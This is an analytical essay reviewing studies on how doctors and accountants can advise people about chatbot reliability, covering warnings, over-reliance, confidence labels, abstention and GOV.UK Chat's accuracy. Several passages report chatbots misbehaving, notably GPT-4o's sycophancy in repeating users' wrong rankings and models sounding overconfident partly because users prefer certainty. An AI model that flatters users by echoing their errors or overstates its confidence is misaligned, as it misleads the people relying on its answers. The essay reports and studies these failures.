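*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer lesson. For about 15 minutes, one group played the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and chose between competing replies, and saw a score of how well they were doing. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money for no stated purpose, or steered them towards a particular hotel, though no real money changed hands.

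People who did the exercise had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than the control group. If half the control group had been persuaded, about 37% of the exercise group would have been. The exercise taught participants how a model works, but it also included examples of manipulation and had them produce persuasive messages, so the result doesn't show that knowing how a model works is what protected them. Participants rated their knowledge of AI more highly afterwards, but these ratings did not explain who resisted. Fan and colleagues had no group that received only a warning, so they can't say whether a few sentences of warning would have worked as well.

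Both experiments measured persuasion, not whether people noticed factual errors. A warning about motives gives someone a reason to discount a one-sided argument. But a chatbot's factual errors, such as a wrong anion gap, usually aren't part of an attempt to persuade, so the warning doesn't help a patient tell which sentence is false.

General warnings have had less effect in studies of factual errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews this research and finds only weak and mixed evidence for such warnings. In a trial by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students who saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice about as readily as students who did not. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific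 false claims. This is nearly the reverse of what Orchinik and Rand found for political persuasion.

Blanchard and colleagues consider descriptions of where a system fails more promising, but they overstate Cabrera's results when they say the experiments showed improvement in all three tasks.

### When people rely less on everything

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) show why a warning must do more than reduce over-reliance. They gave 400 people difficult reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was bad about as often as it was good, and answered again. Some advice came with a disclaimer asking people to verify it. Other versions highlighted words the model had been uncertain about, or gave the reasoning without the answer.

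All three changes reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance, because people also tended to ignore more good advice. Suppose someone follows 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, and a warning lowers those rates to 60% and 45%. She accepts fewer mistakes, but she is no better at telling right advice from wrong advice, since she still follows right advice a third more often. The disclaimer did improve appropriate reliance on the reasoning questions, though not on the jars. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last if people saw the same sentence under every answer.

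Some people need to learn when to trust a system. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) reports that students using ChatGPT on quiz problems ignored correct suggestions and got the answer wrong in 14.6% of attempts, but followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer in only about 4%. Warning these students about ChatGPT's mistakes could easily make their results worse.

Lessons for students have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. It cites a 2025 preprint, co-written by Aru, which reports that a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

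Some failures depend more on how a person asks than on the topic. Language models tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 adults ranked items by their usefulness for survival, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then revised it. People who began with worse rankings got worse advice, partly because GPT-4o repeated their mistakes. Halfway through, about half the participants learned to leave their own assumptions out of their questions and to ask for criticism and evidence. The others learned general tips for writing clear prompts.

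The lesson on sycophancy only partly worked. GPT-4o became much less likely to put a participant's wrong items in exactly the same positions, but it repeated as many of them overall, and the final rankings were no more accurate than the other group's. Both groups had watched an introductory video that mentioned sycophancy, so the comparison may understate the lesson's effect. A doctor can still suggest that patients type in their results without adding their own theories, since this takes no extra effort, but she shouldn't assume that it will prevent sycophancy.

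### When an organisation stands behind the tool

People may also reach a chatbot through their clinic's or bank's website, and they might check it less because they assume the organisation has already done so. Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies of how people use these tools and described the effect of an organisation's branding as understudied. Most experiments record only whether people acted on a wrong answer, so researchers can't tell whether people never doubted the answer, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the mistake.

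Blanchard and colleagues point out that advertising a chatbot as reliable can cancel out the disclaimer posted under it. Courts and regulators have not always let organisations rely on the small print. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The US Federal Trade Commission imposed a $193,000 penalty on DoNotPay for advertising, without evidence, that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer.

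A professional's recommendation, like a clinic's logo, could lead people to check a chatbot's answers less than if they had found it themselves. The advice would then do some harm even if it was accurate. Researchers could test this by giving people the same chatbot answers with no branding, with a clinic's name, or with a doctor's recommendation, and recording how often they open a source or call the practice. Until someone does, a doctor would be wise to recommend a chatbot for a specific task and to say what she hasn't checked.

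### How quickly a taught pattern goes out of date

Nobody seems to have tracked whether the failure patterns people are taught still hold through successive updates of one chatbot. The nearest evidence is a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released a little more than a year apart. Of the five mathematical skills that warranted a warning for GPT-3.5, at least four no longer did for GPT-4o. Both models are now old, but a doctor who warns others about a weak spot in today's chatbot should probably expect to revise her advice within a year.

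Patients who keep following an outdated warning will avoid the chatbot for questions it now answers well, and won't know about any new weakness. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that developers publish revised behaviour descriptions with each update. The revisions would help an adviser only if she read them and could reach the people she had already advised. A clinic could keep the current list on a web page and give patients the link instead of a printed sheet.

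A lesson on how a chatbot works might last longer. A patient who understands that it produces likely text, using only what she has typed and what the company has supplied, might be wary of kinds of mistakes that nobody has listed. This is the best argument for such a lesson, but none of these experiments tested it.

### A test of whether mechanism adds anything

Researchers could settle the question by teaching some people how a model works, some where it fails, some both and some neither. Everyone would first read the same short warning. A random half would then have a ten-minute lesson on how language models produce text, and the other half would have an equally long lesson on something unrelated. Half of all participants, chosen in a separate random draw, would also learn the chatbot's main failure patterns.

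Participants would then see right and wrong answers that a current chatbot had given to patients' questions, and decide whether to act on each one, ignore it or ask a professional. Only some of the mistakes should fit the patterns participants had learned. A month later, the same participants would judge answers from a newer version of the chatbot.

As in a trial of explanations, about 290 people per group, or 580 in all, would be enough to detect whether either lesson reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by ten percentage points. Testing whether the two lessons work better together would take several times as many people. The researchers would also have to count the right answers that people rejected.

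If the lesson on mechanism didn't help patients with mistakes outside the taught patterns or with the newer version's answers, a doctor could skip it and spend the time on examples. If it did help, it would be worth teaching even to patients who already had an accurate list of weak spots.

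## How advice should deal with what is not known

A patient who has learned a chatbot's weak spots still doesn't know how often it is wrong about everything else, and her doctor may not know either. The doctor has to give advice anyway, and what she can honestly recommend depends on exactly what she doesn't know.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's chatbot for questions about tax, benefits and visas, illustrates four kinds of uncertainty. It launched officially in May 2026, runs on Anthropic's Claude models and answers only from guidance published on the government's website.

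According to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the chatbot's latest accuracy figure is 90% across all topics. An accountant can tell a client that about one answer in ten falls short of the government's standard. She shouldn't say that one in ten is false, because assessors accept an answer only if it meets every standard for published guidance, and many rejected answers get part of the question right. She should also mention that the figure comes from the chatbot's developer.

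The error rate on tax questions is unknown. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British tax charity, put common tax questions to the chatbot in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that these tests suggested an accuracy below 90%, but gives no exact figure and warns that the sample was small. This result is compatible with the government's figure. If a tenth of all questions were about tax and the chatbot got only 70% of those right, it could still average 90% by getting 92% of the others right. The accountant can say that the government's figure doesn't show how well the chatbot handles tax, and give a rough range if she has run her own tests.

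LITRG also found a failure whose cause is unknown. When it asked the chatbot whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister, the answer was no. But a gift generally counts as a disposal at market value, so tax may be due. The software may have retrieved the wrong page, or the model may have produced a wrong answer from the right one. An accountant can warn clients about this mistake without knowing its cause, but she can't say whether the chatbot would make the same mistake about a gift of shares or a gift to a son. She should therefore warn them about gifts and property in general. Knowing the cause would let her give a narrower warning and help her judge whether an update had fixed the fault.

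Finally, the chatbot's behaviour may change with the next version. The Government Digital Service (GDS) has raised its accuracy from 76% to 90% and built it so that new models can replace old ones. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that each change should improve the chatbot on at least one of six criteria, such as factual accuracy, without making it worse on the others. But a change can improve answers on average and still worsen the answer to one client's question, so the accountant can truthfully say only which version she tried and when.

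For some questions, there is no error rate to report. Delacroix and colleagues' *Beyond Quantification* (2025) gives the examples of a physician wondering whether to document possible domestic abuse and a teacher judging whether something is culturally sensitive. If a student teacher asks whether a chatbot can judge cultural sensitivity for him, an accuracy score won't help. His mentor should tell him that this is a matter of judgement on which good teachers may disagree.

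### Four ways to advise

An adviser can tell people not to use a tool, to use it and check the answers, or to use it only for certain tasks. She can also decline to advise.

Advising against a tool makes the most sense when a mistake could do serious harm, the user can't detect it, and better help is easy to get. DHInsights' *Guidance for patient use of AI is in the works* (2026) describes an international group that is writing a patient guide to health chatbots. The group has already identified three "red lines": using a chatbot in a medical emergency, using it to calculate a dose, and entering information that identifies the patient. The rule about doses is easy to defend because a patient can ask a pharmacist instead.

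Many people will ignore a ban. OpenAI said that 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to DHInsights. Which?'s *4 ways AI can help with your tax return* cites a 2026 survey by Starling Bank in which one in five sole traders used AI for tax and accounting support. TechRound reports a figure from Dext, a bookkeeping software company, that 77% of accountants and bookkeepers say clients turn to public AI tools for financial help. This doesn't mean that 77% of clients do so.

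Banning a chatbot can cost clients more than telling them to check its answers, as an invented example shows. An accountant has 100 clients, each with a question on which a wrong answer would cost £1,000, and the chatbot gets 10% of such questions wrong. If she tells them all not to use it and 40 do so anyway without checking, four will lose £1,000 each. If she instead tells them to check the answers for £5 each and 80 do so, two of the other 20 will lose £1,000 each, and the total cost, including the checks, is £2,400. At least 77 clients would have to obey the ban for it to cost less than this, even if her own help were free. She can estimate how many clients obey her only by asking them, and those who ignored a ban may not admit it.

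Advising someone to use a tool and check its output works even if the adviser has only a rough idea of the tool's error rate. But the person advised needs something to check the output against, and has to make the effort to check.

Clients need less effort to use a tool within set limits than to check every answer. The adviser can sometimes base these limits on how the tool works. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, points out that GOV.UK Chat draws on the tax authority's public guidance but not its internal manuals, so it may not suit complex questions. However, a client may not recognise that a question is complex. For example, giving a house to a sister sounds simple but can raise complex tax questions.

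An adviser who knows nothing about a tool can honestly decline to advise on it, which avoids lending the tool her reputation but leaves the client with only the company's claims. An accountant can refuse to vouch for a chatbot and still use her knowledge of tax to say, "Don't transfer the house before we've talked." Her profession's rules don't settle whether she should advise clients about the chatbot, since ICAEW's *Topical guidance covering the application of PCRT* (2026) is about members' use of AI in their own tax work.

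Most advisers will need to combine these options. The doctor could forbid questions about doses, allow questions about what an anion gap is, and ask to see anything that would make the patient change her treatment.

### When checking an answer pays

An accountant's client wants to use a chatbot for everyday tax questions. The accountant has tried 30 old questions on it and found no mistakes, but its error rate could still be almost 10%. She doubts that any chatbot is wrong less than 1% of the time, so she puts the rate between 1% and 10%. She will check answers for £5 each, and we assume for now that she always catches an error.

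If p is the chance that an answer is wrong and L is what the client would lose by acting on a wrong answer, leaving the answer unchecked costs the client pL on average. Checking costs £5 whether the answer is right or wrong. Checking therefore pays when pL is greater than £5, that is, when p is greater than £5/L.

| Loss from a wrong answer | Checking pays if the error rate is above | Average loss if unchecked, at 1% | Average loss if unchecked, at 10% | Advice |
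|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 0.5% | £10 | £100 | Always check |
| £100 | 5% | £1 | £10 | Depends on the true rate |
| £20 | 25% | £0.20 | £2 | Don't check every answer |

If the loss is £1,000 or £20, the accountant can give firm advice without knowing the error rate more precisely. Her uncertainty affects the advice only when the loss is between £50, where the threshold is 10%, and £500, where it is 1%.

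She still needs a rule for the questions in between. If she thinks every rate from 1% to 10% is equally likely, the average is 5.5%, and checking pays when the loss is above about £91 (5/0.055). She would get the same figure by trying to keep her worst possible mistake small, because at £91 a check wastes about £4.09 if the true rate is 1%, and skipping it costs about £4.09 too much if the true rate is 10%. She can round the £91 to £100 for the client.

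More testing is also most useful in this range. Suppose a client asks 40 questions a year and would lose £100 on each wrong answer. Checking every answer would cost him £200 a year. That would save him £400 in losses if the error rate were 10%, but only £40 if it were 1%.

Real checks miss some errors. If a check catches only a share s of them, the threshold rises to 5/(sL). If it catches half the errors, the threshold for a £1,000 loss is 1%, so checking still pays across almost the whole range. For a £100 loss, the threshold is 10%, so checking would at best break even, and the accountant should look for a better check.

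The client may also misjudge the loss. Someone who has just read that no tax is due on a gift to his sister will probably think nothing is at stake, when he could owe thousands of pounds. The accountant should therefore name the subjects on which mistakes are expensive instead of leaving the client to estimate. A client who couldn't afford to lose £1,000 even once should check more often than the formula suggests, because the formula relies on averages.

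A doctor usually can't quantify the harm a wrong answer would do, but she can ask how bad it would be and how hard the answer is to check. If a chatbot tells a patient that two medicines are safe together, a mistake could be dangerous and a call to the pharmacist takes five minutes, so the patient should call even if the chatbot is nearly always right.

### A note for the client

The accountant could put her advice in a note like this one.

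> In September 2026 I asked the free version of this chatbot 30 questions that clients sent me last year. It got them all right, but it could still be wrong as often as one time in ten. I don't know how well it will answer your questions in your words, or whether the next version will be as good. Nobody can fully explain how it reaches an answer. If a mistake could cost you £100 or more, or you aren't sure how much it could cost, send me the answer before you act on it and I'll check it for £5. Always send me answers about property, gifts and income from abroad, even if the chatbot says you owe nothing. Don't type in your name or tax reference. If it gets something wrong, stop using it for that subject and tell me. Stop too if it contradicts a letter from the tax office. Ask me for a new note if the app announces a new version, if the tax rules change, or by 31 March 2027 at the latest.

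The first paragraph is based on her test and some arithmetic, while in the second she admits she does not know. The £100 rule follows from the calculation, which uses a lower limit of 1% that is only her guess. She chose the subjects in the third paragraph partly because LITRG found a similar chatbot making a mistake about a gift, and also because she knows where mistakes are expensive. The expiry date is another guess, and she should say so if the client asks.

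### Whether admitting doubt costs an expert trust

An adviser may worry that a client who reads "I don't know" will trust her less. In *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, some doctors thought that openness about uncertainty builds trust, while others feared that patients would doubt their competence. One saw no point in telling a patient that a scan might have missed something, because it would only send him home worried.

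Patients disagree too. Some participants in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* thought a doctor who used words such as "likely" was more honest, but a few felt he lacked confidence. Some also thought patients told about the uncertainty would be more likely to follow advice about when to come back. That would matter a great deal for a note telling clients when to stop, but it is the participants' opinion, not a measurement of what patients did.

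Experiments show that trust in experts depends partly on who raises the doubt. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, people who read news stories found scientists more trustworthy when the scientists themselves disclosed the uncertainty in their work. In another study by the same researcher, however, trust rose more when outside researchers disclosed it. People also tend to trust experts less when the experts contradict each other than when they agree that something is uncertain. Patients may therefore trust a clinic's doctor and nurse less if the doctor recommends a chatbot and the nurse forbids it than if both admit that nobody has tested it.

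*Precision cancer medicine and the doctor-patient relationship* reports that patients tolerate uncertain test results better if someone has explained the uncertainty before the test. An adviser who gives clients the note before they start using the tool may help them in the same way.

Disclosing uncertainty can also reduce trust. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* describes a randomised trial about COVID-19 vaccines, but it also cites studies in which doctors who voiced uncertainty lowered patients' confidence and satisfaction. Hyde (2026), in *Patients might distrust honest doctors*, argues that doctors have a duty to disclose uncertainty even though it often breeds distrust. He suggests hedging carefully and setting realistic expectations, but thinks these work only if the doctor and patient already have a good relationship.

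All this evidence is thin. *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care*, a systematic review, found only 19 articles to include. *A scoping review of practice recommendations for clinicians' communication of uncertainty* found eleven publications recommending that clinicians acknowledge uncertainty openly, but only three studies with data to support them. In one of the three, cancer patients better understood how much survival times vary when someone had explicitly discussed the variation with them. These studies also deal with uncertainty about an illness or treatment. A doctor may lose less trust by saying she doesn't know how reliable a chatbot is than by saying she is unsure about an illness or treatment, since few patients expect her to be an expert on chatbots.

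### Tools that express doubt or refuse to answer

Advising people would be easier if chatbot answers came with a sign of when to doubt them. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested labels meant to do this. Each of 5,151 American adults saw one chatbot conversation about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Some participants saw a label or sentence expressing high or low confidence, others saw sources, and a control group saw neither.

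People shown a high-confidence label rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those shown a low-confidence label rated it at 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The label therefore affected people's judgement about as much as the answer's correctness did, and neither affected it much. The labels' effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. But because Warren and colleagues attached both high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, the experiment can't show how much an accurate label would help.

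People also disagree about what the labels mean. In interviews, some of Warren's participants took "85% confident" to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. An adviser can correct that misunderstanding in a sentence.

An AI's stated confidence also affects how sure people are of their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's advice, but no more accurate. It also discusses a study in which displaying the AI's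 confidence didn't improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. A client who sees a warning on a tax answer will likewise struggle to judge the answer unless he can ask someone else.

Models can't yet identify their own mistakes precisely. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, explain that a model's confidence can match its overall accuracy without separating its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help the user tell which answers are wrong. In their simulation, a model was wrong 25% of the time and had confidence scores about as informative as those of real models. To cut its error rate to 5% by declining to answer when its confidence was low, it had to withhold 52% of its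 right answers, or 390 of the 750 it would otherwise have given for every 1,000 questions.

Yona and colleagues would rather have models answer and express any doubt they have, meaning that the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. Expressing this doubt is easier than spotting errors because it depends only on the model's internal state. But a model that wrongly says "no tax is due" every time would still sound confident. A chatbot's doubt is a reason for clients to check its answer, but they shouldn't skip checking just because it sounds confident.

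Current models often sound more certain than they should, and commercial pressure may be part of the reason. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) links the problem partly to training on people's preferences, since users prefer answers that sound certain.

Some AI tools decline to answer when they are unsure. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects whether people follow the advice they do receive. In the experiment, 455 people made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card, and could revise each one after seeing an AI's advice. For about half of them, the AI responded to two of the decisions with "No advice available." The researchers compared how often the two groups switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where everyone received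 advice.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial expertise highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The two groups' responses to abstention differed by a statistically significant amount, though the drop among people with lower self-rated expertise was not significant on its own. Among the self-rated experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline. When their first choice was poor, those who always received advice accepted 56.7% of it early on and 41.4% later, while acceptance held steady among those whose AI sometimes abstained.

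Wolczynski and colleagues think that experts tire of weighing advice against their own judgement, and that abstention gives them a rest. The experts did report less mental effort, but in the researchers' own analysis this accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the roughly 15-point increase, and most of the increase remains unexplained.

This result doesn't show that abstention helps people avoid mistakes. The AI's advice was always sound, so accepting more of it could do no harm. The AI also abstained at random, although participants had read that it would advise when its input was useful, and they never learned whether their decisions were good. An accountant who uses such a tool herself might benefit from its abstentions, but her client is more likely to resemble the other group, who gained nothing and may have accepted slightly less of the good advice.

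Clients also need to know what to do when a tool won't answer. GDS prefers a partial answer, or none, to a misleading one, and has designed GOV.UK Chat to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. It now answers 88% of questions within its scope. An accountant can tell her client to contact her if a tool refuses to answer, instead of rewording the question until it does.

A partial answer helps only if people read all of it. When LITRG asked the chatbot whether a pensioner on £33,000 had to pay back a government heating payment, its answer began with a plain no, which is wrong for anyone whose other income takes the total over £35,000. The chatbot then suggested checking for other income, but someone who stopped at the first line would have missed that.

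### Three examples of published advice

O'Reilly's *5 prompts to help patients get the most out of AI chatbots* presents advice from the American Medical Association (AMA). Patients can ask a chatbot for common causes of their symptoms, plain explanations, information relevant to their situation, treatment options, and questions to ask their doctor. *How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* is an eight-step clinical guide. LITRG's article about GOV.UK Chat is for taxpayers. The table compares all three with the five parts of the accountant's note.

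| | AMA's prompts | Mental health guide | LITRG on GOV.UK Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone tested, and when | Cites no tests | Trials of chatbots, without dates | Common tax questions, May 2026 |
| What is unknown | Warns in general that information may be incomplete or outdated | Whether the benefits last | How accurate the chatbot is on tax |
| What to check | Points patients to their doctor | The tool's evidence and privacy policy | The whole answer and the linked guidance |
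| When to stop | Emergencies, diagnosis, treatment decisions | Suicidal thoughts, psychosis, severe substance use | Complex questions and decisions on whether to act |
| When to ask again | No advice | Suggests checking how often the developer updates the tool | No advice |

Bean's experiment with members of the public provides good evidence for the AMA's warnings that chatbots can sound confident when wrong and that results depend on how patients ask. The AMA's prompts are less well founded. The first invites a list of possible causes, but Bean's participants were bad at choosing from such lists, and the AMA tells patients not to rely on a chatbot for diagnosis. Another prompt asks patients for their age, gender and lifestyle, although the AMA also tells them to protect their privacy by leaving out personal details. A doctor can resolve this conflict by telling patients to include their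 age and medicines but leave out their name and date of birth.

"AI can't diagnose" is best read as a rule for patients rather than a claim about what the models can do, because the models in Bean's study usually named a relevant condition when they had all the facts. The rule is still sensible, since patients often leave facts out. The AMA would persuade sceptical patients more easily if it gave that reason.

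The mental health guide is the clearest of the three about what is known and what isn't. It reports that some studies found short-term benefits for anxiety and depression, strongest after eight weeks, but that in one meta-analysis these had largely faded three months later. It adds that many trials compared a chatbot with a waiting list or written information, so they can't show that a chatbot does as well as a therapist. A clinician can truthfully pass all this on, but should add that a trial of one chatbot doesn't show that another works, and that the patient may well be using one that hasn't been tested.

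LITRG gives people the clearest idea of what a mistake looks like, because it prints examples of right, wrong and misleading answers. Its advice to read the whole answer follows from the question about the heating payment. Its advice to take screenshots is useful because an accountant can't find out what went wrong without seeing what the chatbot wrote. But LITRG doesn't say how many questions it asked or how many answers were wrong, so readers can't use its test to decide when checking is worthwhile. LITRG's *Using apps, AI and online tax tools safely*, which covers general chatbots, adds that people should make sure an answer uses UK and not US tax rules, which almost anyone can check. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) suggests that accountants remind clients that they remain responsible for their own tax, which is true but doesn't help clients find an error.

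The patients' guide that DHInsights describes is due later in 2026. Its developers plan to survey experts before approving the advice, but they already list "checking facts" among the best uses of a chatbot, surprisingly, since chatbots often get facts wrong. Agreement among experts would show only that they share an opinion, so the guide should mark which recommendations have been tested with patients and give a date by which readers should look for a new edition.
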